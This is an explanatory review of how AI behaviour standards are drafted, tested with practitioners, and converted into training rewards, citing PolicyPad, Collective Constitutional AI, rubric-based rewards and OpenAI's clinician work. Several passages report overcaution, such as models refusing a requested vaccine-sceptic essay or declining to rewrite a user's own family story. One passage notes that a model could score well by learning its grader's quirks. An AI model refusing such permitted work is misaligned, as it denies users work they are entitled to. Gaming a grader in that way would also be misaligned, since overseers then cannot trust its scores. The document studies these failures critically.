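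GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassment in 47 of every 1,000 cases when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 when given the full document. The smallest model tested, GPT-5.4 Nano, benefited less from the full document. It tended to react to harmful keywords and overlook the exceptions. This adds to the suspicion that C3AI's results partly reflect the limits of a small model.

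People found the long documents harder to use than models did. In 301 of every 1,000 conversations, three annotators failed to agree on whether the user was seeking help with a non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three models reading the same document. The annotators often relied on their own intuition instead. If the editors' standard grew to this length, they might no longer be able to apply it themselves, although they could still review individual rulings made under it.

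### When two clauses conflict

Clear rules can still conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by finding where models disagree. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write user requests that set the two against each other. Twelve models answered each request, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If half the models score 1 and half score 5, the standard deviation is 2. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

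The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If models give very different answers and every one breaks some clause, it may be impossible to satisfy all the clauses at once. For instance, when some requests asked for risky information that could have a legitimate research use, refusing went against a clause about assuming good intentions, while helping went against the clauses on safety.

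This is only suggestive, because difficult requests could cause both disagreement and mistakes even under a perfectly clear standard. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to different readings of the spec. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge accepted the refusal as polite pushback, while another read the spec as entitling users to have their own material rewritten.

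Agreement between models doesn't show that a standard is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the spec they should have presented perspectives from across the range of opinion. OpenAI has since reorganised the spec and replaced these models, so these faults may be gone, but the method can be used on any standard.

The editors' own standard probably has a conflict of this kind. Suppose an answer about the Kalmar Union explains what a king is. One judge might pass it for defining an essential concept, and another might fail it for talking down to the reader. The editors could settle this by ruling that answers should define "personal union" but not "king".

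## How is a standard tested on real cases and revised?

The editors might never notice the conflict over explaining what a king is if they only read their rules. People who write a standard will miss many problems like this until they see how a model applies it, so it makes sense to test a draft on actual conversations before paying for training.

### Nineteen workshops with OpenAI

Between January and April 2024, OpenAI and a small group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine American mental health experts, eight of whom had doctorates in clinical psychology. The experts were to decide how a model should answer users' mental health questions. In the early weeks they mostly sorted example questions into categories. Later they drafted rules in a shared spreadsheet, voted on them and merged similar ones. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports four observations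 from the 15 weeks.

The experts could not see how a model would apply their rules. Therapists sometimes play down a client's feelings on purpose, but one expert thought a model would struggle to identify when this helps, so the group wrote a rule against playing down feelings. Nobody checked whether a model given the rule would follow it, or whether its answers would get worse in other ways. Another expert worried that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts were free to experiment with public chatbots during the workshops, but the researchers never saw them do so.

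The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, especially category names. The facilitators thought a language model could polish the text afterwards. That would save time, but the experts would still need to check its edits, since small changes in wording can weaken a rule.

Example conversations, or scenarios, led to richer discussion and more specific suggestions. When a user in one scenario mentioned dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe they were, how long they had lasted and who could support the user. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, and a third wanted the model to find out what therapy the user could afford. Scenarios also revealed repeated mistakes that were obvious candidates for a rule. The researchers did not compare rules written with and without scenarios, so these benefits are their impression from watching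 the work for months.

Finally, the experts valued working together in real time. They heard points that had never occurred to them and settled most disagreements quickly. But quick agreement can also mean that people are holding back objections. In later sessions with other groups, Feng and colleagues saw participants rarely challenge one another, perhaps out of politeness.

### Drafting with a model at hand

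The researchers built PolicyPad, a tool that lets experts test rules as they write them. They showed three prototypes to the workshop experts. The first was a shared document beside a chatbot that followed whatever the document said. The experts kept returning to the scenarios while they wrote, so the researchers eventually put the scenarios in the document.

A session with the finished tool goes roughly like this:

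1. The group reads a few scenarios, each of which ends with the chatbot's latest response.
2. The group agrees on heuristics, which are tests of a good standard rather than of a good response. For example, a rule that applies only in some situations should say which.
3. Members draft rules together in the shared document.
4. Each member privately regenerates the model's responses under the new draft, or continues a conversation to see whether a rule holds up.
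5. The group revises the rules, adds scenarios if it needs them, and starts again.

When the group saves a new version, the tool regenerates the latest response in every scenario, so members can see whether a rule that fixed one response made another worse.

Group members can also edit a response until they like it, then have a second language model suggest a rule that would have produced the edited version. If the encyclopedia's editors deleted "Don't worry" from an answer, the model might suggest a rule against reassuring the reader. The editors could then save the rule and check whether it had made their other answers too cold.

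The model gets the draft only through its system prompt, and nobody trained a model on the draft's rules. Feng and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, because it was capable but had no detailed standard trained into it beyond basic safeguards. The experts therefore saw how a model behaves when told to follow their rules.

### What 22 experts wrote

To evaluate PolicyPad, the researchers recruited ten mental health experts, with an average of 10.5 years' practical experience, and twelve legal experts, with an average of 5.6. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the OpenAI workshops. Working in eight groups of two to four, the participants wrote two parts of a standard, one on conversational tone and one on strict limits on what the model may do. Each group wrote one part with PolicyPad and the other with a simpler version, and had 25 minutes for each. The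 simpler version had the same shared document and the same model, but no built-in scenarios, heuristics or suggested rules. Groups could ask for a list of the users' opening messages.

The main measure was how many rules were new. GPT-4.1 compared each rule with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's early principles and principles from an earlier project with legal experts. It did this three times, each with a different definition of novelty. Two of the researchers then reviewed the rules that passed all three comparisons. Their separate verdicts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41), so they discussed their differences and counted a rule as not new if they still disagreed.

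By this measure, 40 of the rules written with PolicyPad were new (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the simpler version (18.2%). These figures imply totals of about 77 and 55 rules, so the groups also wrote more rules overall with PolicyPad.

Many of the new rules covered when the model should refer users to a person. Anthropic's early principles mostly steered Claude away from legal advice altogether. One legal group instead allowed the model to answer questions about what a user can do, but wanted it to refer questions about what the user should do to a lawyer. Another group wanted the model to refer users to a legal expert once they needed to share confidential information.

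Other rules described procedures. Motivational interviewing was acceptable in ordinary conversations but not when someone was at immediate risk. In a crisis, the model should give the helpline details with little other text. One mental health group wanted the model to warn users early that the chat was not confidential, then invite questions about this.

The experts also wanted the model to ask more questions before helping. A legal group wanted it to find out where the user lives before giving a full answer, because the law differs from place to place. Two mental health groups wanted it to assess risk more fully first, and one listed questions about how long the problem had lasted and what the user had already tried.

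A new rule isn't necessarily a good one. When groups rated rules written by others in their field, both versions typically scored 4 out of 5, and raters did not differ significantly in how important they found the rules' concerns or how much they agreed with the rules. General documents like the Model Spec leave out most professional detail, so almost any such detail counts as new. Some of the new detail may have come from the language model that suggested rules, since the groups accepted every suggestion it made. The researchers do not report how many of the 40 new rules began as the model's suggestions.

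More seriously, nobody measured how well the finished rules worked on conversations the groups had not seen. Each group started with five scenarios for each part, and rules that improve the answers to those five could make other answers worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that different scenarios might have produced different rules. A better test would hold back some scenarios and have other practitioners blindly compare answers written with and without the standard.

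The groups also disagreed with each other. Some mental health experts accepted a model that acts like a therapist as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists, while others did not want one at all. Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to suggest legal action, but others saw no problem, since a model isn't bound by lawyers' professional rules. In the earlier project, legal experts had unanimously opposed such suggestions. A standard written by three people can therefore depend heavily on who they are. Feng and colleagues propose further sessions with scenarios aimed at each disagreement. These might show that people who disagree about "acting like a therapist" agree about most actual replies.

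They recommend holding these sessions after a model's basic safety training and before any training that uses the standard. They do not report whether OpenAI trained a model on the rules from the 2024 workshops, though the company has since involved clinicians in training.

### Disagreeing about a case or about a rule

When two people argue over a rule, they may want different things, or they may want the same thing but read the rule differently. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system that separates these possibilities. They tested it with students writing rules for their own use of AI in a course, so the rules governed the students rather than a model.

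For each concrete case, the system asks two questions. Every student votes on whether the case should be allowed, whatever the rules say. Separately, a label records whether the current rule allows it, and any student can correct the label. Comparing the two shows what the group needs to discuss:

| Majority vote on the case | Label for the current rule | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Forbids | Keep the rule |
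| Forbid | Allows | Change the rule |
| Forbid | Ambiguous | Clarify the rule |
| Unsure | Any | Discuss the case first |

The encyclopedia's editors could check their ban on direct address by voting on a sober first-aid answer that tells the reader, "Call an ambulance if you cannot wake the person." If most of them would allow the answer, the ban is too broad.

Kuo and colleagues tried the system for three days in two university classes with 68 students. Within each class they randomly assigned students to the full system or to a version without the case features and AI assistants. At the end, each group voted on its own rules:

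| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average disagreement | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Disagreement is measured with the entropy formula that He and colleagues used for different readings of a rule. A lower figure means closer agreement.

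The percentages make the advantage in the second class look larger than it was. The two groups there had nearly the same number of well-supported rules (8 and 7) and differed mainly in how many unpopular ones they proposed. There were also only four groups, and a couple of persuasive students could have shifted the result in any of them.

The students' reasons for their edits suggest that the system helped them use each other's examples. Students without the case features still based 53% of their edits on specific cases, almost as many as students with them (58%), so people seem to think in examples even without the features. But only 19% of the edits made without the features responded to a case that someone else had shared, compared with 32% in the full system.

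Students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality between the sets of rules. Some liked being able to look up whether a particular use was allowed, while others found the case-based rules too long to keep track of. One instructor thought the case-based rules were more nuanced but repetitive. The two instructors, who were also among the researchers, merged the rules into official course policies. A professional group would probably need to merge its rules too, and should check the result against the original cases, because merging can remove details that the cases brought out.

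### Three communities with their own models

After its work with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gave communities a way to write constitutions for their own models. CIP's *Community Models* describes three such communities: Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison terms. Members proposed and voted on principles through Polis, and only principles with high support in every opinion group went into the constitution. For each question, the model drafted an answer, checked it against the constitution and revised it before replying, without any training on the constitution.

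All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members often made little use of the models. CIP noticed that people tended to offer abstract values before concrete needs. They easily agreed that a model should be fair or respectful, but found it much harder to say what this meant for its answers or where existing models fell short. CIP now suggests starting with questions that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong for the community.

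This fits what Feng and colleagues saw in their workshops, although CIP did not compare the two approaches directly. Abstract values are only one possible reason for the low use. CIP points out that people can usually get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by rewording their request, so a shared constitution adds little to a personal assistant. It expects collective rules to matter more in systems that users cannot adjust, such as a hospital's triage software.

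The Second Life Project's constitution shows how much concrete experience can add. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them to parole agents, so the usual advice to talk to a professional may put a former prisoner at risk. The group's constitution required its model to always recommend legal counsel over the parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this need.

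### Keeping disagreement in the document

Testing on cases will leave some disagreements unresolved. Beltoft and colleagues propose recording them in the constitution, which they call a living constitution because people keep revising it as their values and circumstances change. They think every passage should state where it came from and who wrote it, and that the document should consist of separate sections that people can replace one at a time. They criticise Claude's current constitution because its parts depend so heavily on each other that another country could not easily adopt only some of them.

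Each provision, meaning a single rule or commitment, would have one of three labels:

- **Settled:** people have deliberated and no serious objection remains. Most provisions should be settled, including those based on human rights.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith. The constitution gives a main version and one or more minority versions, with the same standing and a record of who supported each.
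- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the question open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. This suits a model that works in several countries with conflicting laws.

Whoever proposes to label a provision contested has to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, divides recognisable groups rather than individuals, and is about values rather than facts. This requirement is meant to stop people from avoiding hard decisions by calling everything contested. The same committee should write the main and minority versions, so that the minority's text isn't lower in quality. It would review contested provisions regularly and could eventually make a minority version the main one.

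These conditions could be difficult to apply, as the reminder that a chatbot is an AI shows. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed partly over values, but one also worried that a cold reply would make people close the chat, which a trial could test. It is also unclear whether psychiatrists who share a clinical philosophy count as a group. If they don't, the constitution could lose the kind of principled disagreement that professional standards need to record.

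A label also doesn't determine what the model should say. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to whoever trains or deploys the model. It might present several views, use the main version by default, or refer the question to a person. A summary of differing clinical opinions would be a poor reply to a user in distress, so a developer would still have to choose.

Nobody has trained a model on such a constitution. Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half citizens chosen by lot. With up to 55% of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions, at least 90% of the accepted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs. The same was true with up to 80% of citizens flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement.

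Much of this resilience comes from the assumption that developers always act in good faith. In the simulation, an honest committee member supports a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and a dishonest one supports it 95% of the time. If all 25 citizens on the committee were dishonest, a harmful provision would get about

25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes

This is just above the 25 required. Without developers on the committee, the same thing would happen if only half the citizens were dishonest. When the researchers gave developers three-quarters of the seats, dishonest citizens could do almost no damage, but honest citizens also had much less power.

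The simulation also showed that the committee could fall behind even with no dishonest citizens. At the end, about 465 items were still waiting for the committee, and 23% of harmless proposals had not made it into the document. A profession that invites its members to suggest changes will need enough people to read them.

### When participation means supplying data

A simulation that assumes honest developers cannot address an old worry about public participation, that the organisers may ignore what the public says. The city planning writer Sherry Arnstein argued in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She described a ladder of participation that rises from consultation staged for show to citizen control. Beltoft and colleagues place citizens' suggestions under their own scheme on the middle rungs, which Arnstein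 called tokenism, because a committee makes the decisions. They admit that no design can easily stop the committee from ignoring what citizens propose.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, apply this criticism to AI. Developers can describe almost any human contribution as participation, including the work of more than 49,000 online workers who checked pictures for the image collection ImageNet. These workers improved the collection but had no say in how it would be used. Birhane and colleagues add that consultations run by private companies cannot replace democratic decisions on major public matters.

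Writing principles does not automatically avoid this problem. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that projects such as Collective Constitutional AI and Bergman and colleagues' focus groups consulted people but gave them no power over the final model. They report that, in its later models, Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* warns that people may lose some of the ways they now have to contest a model's values as developers replace human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges.

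Some replies defend supplying data as participation. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed people who saw it that way, including a woman whose job had been to train a model with her clinical expertise in mental health. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) also counts such work, but requires documented influence that people can link to a change in the system or its governance. A clinician could then see which of her suggestions became rules and which were dropped. This record would make it harder for a developer to claim falsely that it had listened, but it would not give her a right to any influence.

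*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should extend beyond the wording of rules to a system's infrastructure, objectives and design. Feng and colleagues think even writing rules gives experts some say in whether AI replaces them. For example, a therapist could write a rule that stops the model from imitating therapy, although this only works if the developer adopts it.

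Communities have the firmest control when they own something that developers need. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They refused to give the recordings to companies, insisting that any technology built from them directly benefit the Māori. Birhane and colleagues contrast this with Masakhane, a volunteer network that built translation data for African languages. Companies could profit from the data Masakhane shared without doing anything for the speakers. Professional standards are harder to withhold than recordings, because a competitor can copy twelve rules from a published page.

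Peter and Devlin suggest that communities could train small add-ons to a shared model and license them, keeping the right to withdraw permission. They imagine this for video-game characters who represent a community. They prefer public oversight for a chatbot that informs voters, because voters could end up hearing only one side if each political party ran its own model. So they do not treat full ownership as best in every case. CIP's experience is another reason for caution, because its communities wrote their own constitutions and still made little use of the models.

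For practitioners, much depends on what happens after a standard's first version. The encyclopedia's management can override its editors. Once a developer has trained a rule into a model, the right to revise the document has little effect unless there is some way to make the developer retrain it.

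## How does a standard become a training signal, and what did the trained models do?

A model is trained either to raise a score or to imitate text, so developers must first convert a standard into one of these. They usually have a judge compare pairs of answers, have a judge score each answer against a rubric, or have practitioners write answers for the model to imitate.

### Comparing answers by a principle

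Suppose the encyclopedia's editors want a model to stop talking down to readers. Training by comparison would go roughly like this:

1. The developer collects questions that readers might ask.
2. The model writes two answers to each question.
3. A judge reads the question, both answers and a principle, such as "Choose the response that is less condescending to the reader", and picks one answer.
4. The developer fits a reward model to thousands of these picks, just as for human preferences, and trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

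Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, training lowers

loss = −log σ(β × (*g*chosen − *g*rejected))

Here σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), and *g* is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current model and its probability before training. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At the start of training, both *g*s are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

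In Constitutional AI, a judge compares pairs of answers, using one principle drawn at random for each pair. With 75 principles, the judge would use a rule about crisis helplines in only about one in 75 of the comparisons that involve a crisis. It would also have to apply that rule to answers on unrelated topics, such as train times. Random selection therefore suits principles that apply almost everywhere, such as being respectful, better than professional rules for particular situations.

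### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric can be specific to each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a judge check each criterion separately and calculate

reward = Σ (*w* × *c*) / Σ *w*

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Say the editors' rubric for a question about the Kalmar Union gives 5 points for stating in the first sentence what the union was, 3 for defining "personal union", and minus 4 for talking down to the reader. With the −4 in the formula as it stands, a perfect answer would score 8 / 4 = 2. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this by wording each fault as something to avoid and making its weight positive. An answer that gets the first sentence right, leaves the term undefined and doesn't talk down then scores

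(5 + 0 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 4) = 9/12 = 0.75

Whether 0.75 is good depends on the model's other attempts. Gunjal and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three criteria | 12/12 = 1.00 | +1.60 |
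| Leaves the term undefined | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Talks down to the reader | 8/12 = 0.67 | −0.53 |
| Buries the main point | 7/12 = 0.58 | −1.07 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only score differences within a group affect the advantage, so giving 4 points for avoiding a fault has the same effect as deducting 4 for committing it.

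A criterion has no effect if every answer in the group meets it or every answer fails it. For example, if the model never defines "personal union" in its answers, giving that criterion more weight will not train it to do so.

### Writing or editing the answers

Practitioners can write answers the model would never produce, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on them, as OpenAI did for PALMS. Editing the model's answers is usually quicker, and it also produces a comparison, because the editor evidently prefers the edited version to the original. Both methods take a lot of a professional's time, and the model may still copy features of the answers that don't matter.

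### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In their 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used comparisons to train a model on principles from the public. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution cannot meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. They then applied a cut-off for support and merged similar statements, which left 75 principles.

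They reworded each statement as an instruction to a judge, changing as little as possible. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Some statements fitted this form badly. The wish for AI to be "humanity's helpers" became an instruction to choose the response that "most acts as humanity's helpers", which gives a judge little basis for choosing between two answers to a tax question.

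A second model was trained on Anthropic's own principles. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

The public model showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, and the public constitution had a principle about accessibility for disabled people that Anthropic's lacked. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's principles apparently gave a slightly more harmless model, but the paper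 labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons.

The models also behaved differently in ways that fit their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model declined more often to give political opinions, probably because its principles stress impartiality. A similar tendency may account for part of its lower bias on BBQ, since a model that doesn't guess can't give a stereotyped answer.

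Because only the constitutions differed, they are the likely cause of the difference in bias. But Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. The experiment also cannot show that the principles had to come from the public, since a developer could have written one about disability. The researchers had no way to measure whether the model followed its 75 principles. C3AI later measured this for Anthropic's early list and found that training had made a model slightly worse at following it.

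### Changing who is counted

Researchers later used the public's 75 principles to evaluate a different approach, which still trains models on preferences but changes whose preferences count. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 by sortition from the 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM. Sortition, which is also used to form citizens' assemblies, selects people by lot within quotas. Here the quotas matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion.

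The researchers used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750. They trained a third copy on all the comparisons, but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn for the panel. GPT-5.2 then wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the principle. The model trained on everyone's comparisons without weighting lost to the panel model in 61.8% of comparisons and to the reweighted model in 52.0%.

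The reweighted model gained much less than the panel model, which casts some doubt on Sana and colleagues' view that the gains came from a more representative mix of people. They prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over many possible panels, so if representativeness explained the gains, the two models should have improved by about the same amount.

The panel model also had only a tenth as much data as the model trained on the full set. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel model saw each of its comparisons about 20 times, while the full-set model saw each of its own only twice. Another model with little data, trained on 230 raters from PRISM's representative US sample, came second. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers trained the two small-data models for fewer steps, but they do not report results for a randomly chosen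 panel of 145, which would be the obvious control. Although the panel resembled the US population on paper, only 56 of its members were in the US.

Even the 52.0% may not come from demographics, because the weights also stop raters who supplied many comparisons from dominating, and the model trained on everyone had no such correction.

This approach could still be useful to a profession. If hospital nurses supplied most of the comparisons, for example, a developer could give more weight to those from community nurses. The model would still learn only from the nurses' choices, not their reasons.

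### Physicians' rubrics as a reward

The best comparison of training signals comes from medicine. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
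| Judge's overall mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Reinforcement learning scored 10.9 points higher when the judge used a physicians' rubric than when it relied on its own opinion. Both models went through the same kind of training, so the gain comes from the content of the rubrics. Training a model to copy expert answers did worst, even though such answers take a lot of effort to write. An expert answer shows the model only one good response, while grading against a rubric can show what is wrong with each of its own attempts.

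The physicians' rubrics did no better than those from a language model that had seen a reference answer. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to mean much, because another run with similar machine-written rubrics scored 37.2%. This suggests that in a profession with good written answers, a language model could draft the rubrics and practitioners could correct them. The reference answers seem to supply much of the expertise, since the score dropped to 32.0% without them.

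Practitioners might also be able to spend less time arguing over weights. Removing the weights from the machine-written rubrics raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the faults to avoid made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the language model was bad at predicting which faults matter, which may take a practitioner. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than criteria written for each question.

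In the runs with physicians' rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score out of 10 instead of applying the formula. This worked better overall, but it leaves the weight of each criterion to the judge.

These results mostly reflect medical knowledge. For example, one machine-written rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, which is a fact about treatment rather than a view about how to speak to a patient. The test also scored answers with the same kind of rubric used in training. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so a model could also have scored well by learning GPT-4o mini's quirks.

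### A hundred graded examples

Writing a rubric for every conversation would be impractical for most professions. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried using about 100 graded examples instead. The researchers, who work for the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to reword users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents.

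Experts gave each example 0, 1 or 2 and explained why. Their explanations became four criteria: keeping the question's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping important names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). During training, a judge scored every rewording from 0 to 2 on each criterion. A rewording with full marks except for a 1 on being specific gets

0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 × ½ + 0.15 = 0.875

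The reward combined this expert score with an automatic one for whether the search found the answer.

Degrees of success matter because of how GRPO works. If a pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt in a group the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. When each of *n* attempts has a chance *p* of passing, this happens with probability

*p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 10% chance of passing a hard question, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. In a test before training, only 6.5% of groups of attempts had any difference in reward under pass-or-fail scoring. A finer-grained automatic score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the expert rubric raised it to about 44%.

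But the automatic score alone didn't help. The search found the answer among its top three documents 71.9% of the time, the same as with the users' original wording. With the expert rubric, it did so 73.6% to 74.0% of the time, depending on the rubric's weight.

The experts' criteria account for only about two points of improvement. The gain of up to six points that Bansal and colleagues emphasise is measured against the pass-or-fail reward. The two-point gain is credible because only the reward changed between runs, and two judges that were not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher.

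It is less clear whether experts were needed. Any competent engineer might have thought to preserve the meaning and keep the names. The researchers tested the method on general-knowledge questions, where financial expertise would make little difference, and they did not test a rubric written by non-experts.

### ChatGPT and 170 clinicians

OpenAI trained a widely used model with far more help from practitioners. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal responses, and others analysed or rated the model's responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal and undesired behaviour in such conversations, and outside experts reviewed its definitions. For example, if a frightened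 user said that aircraft were stealing their thoughts, the model was meant to take the user seriously without agreeing.

OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common. It also reports results from difficult test conversations:

| Subject | Follows the guides, August GPT-5 (automated) | Follows the guides, October GPT-5 (automated) | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o (rated by clinicians) |
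|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) identifies the two GPT-5 versions as those of 15 August and 3 October.

The automated results look impressive, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, which score the model against guides that OpenAI also wrote and used in training. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. If it found them by looking for the August model's failures, almost any different model would have done better on them.

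The clinicians' ratings are more independent and show a smaller improvement. They cover more than 1,800 responses but compare the October model with GPT-4o, an older model that differed in many ways besides this training, so they can't show how much the clinicians' work added. The 65% fall for self-harm in everyday use can't be attributed to that work alone either, because OpenAI introduced other safeguards at the same time and now sends some sensitive conversations to a different, safer model.

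The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If half the responses were undesirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so these figures would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate agreement. Because the clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of cases, a model that follows OpenAI's guides 97% of the time is following one reading of good care, and some of the 170 clinicians would presumably have written the guides differently.

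OpenAI does not explain how it turned the guides and ideal responses into a training signal. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no scores. By then, a California court was combining several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding.

### LearnLM and the trouble with one ideal of teaching

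Google first trained LearnLM on a single idea of good teaching, then abandoned that approach. For the first version, in May 2024, its researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of tutoring, many of them written by a language model. After talking to schools and education companies, they concluded that ideal teaching was "prohibitively difficult to define", because what suits one subject, age group or culture may be wrong for another (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024, *LearnLM*). Schools and companies mostly wanted a model that obeyed instructions such as "do not give away the answer", even when a pupil tried to get round them. Fine-tuning separately for each use was also too expensive to repeat every time the underlying model improved.

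The team therefore trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions it received. Each example conversation began with a description of the teaching it contained. The descriptions had to be specific, because a model learns to ignore vague instructions that don't help it predict the tutor's next message. Raters then judged new responses by how well they followed the instructions, and a reward model learned from their judgements. This second stage worked much better than the examples alone. The team mixed this data into Gemini's ordinary post-training so that the model would keep its other abilities.

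To test LearnLM, experts in teaching played learners in 49 scenarios, and more than 200 other experts compared the conversations. On average, the experts who compared the conversations preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, with a preference strength of 13%. Those who had played the learners showed no clear preference. Some praised LearnLM for making them work for the answer, while others found it patronizing or too reluctant to help. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the same amount of other material, so it's unclear how much of LearnLM's advantage came from the content of the teaching material and how much from the extra training.

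Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) argue in *TeachLM* that if nobody can write down what good teaching is, instructions can't convey it. At Polygence, a tutoring company, they had spent months refining the instructions for a chatbot tutor, and each new situation required more of them. They then fine-tuned existing models on material from more than 100,000 hours of real tutoring, which may contain some of the tutors' tacit knowledge. With the resulting model, students did twice as much of the talking, and conversations had 50% more turns.

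However, Perczel and colleagues simulated the students with another model trained on the same sessions, so these simulated students may have responded best to a tutor that sounded like the ones in the sessions. Students who talk more also don't necessarily learn more.

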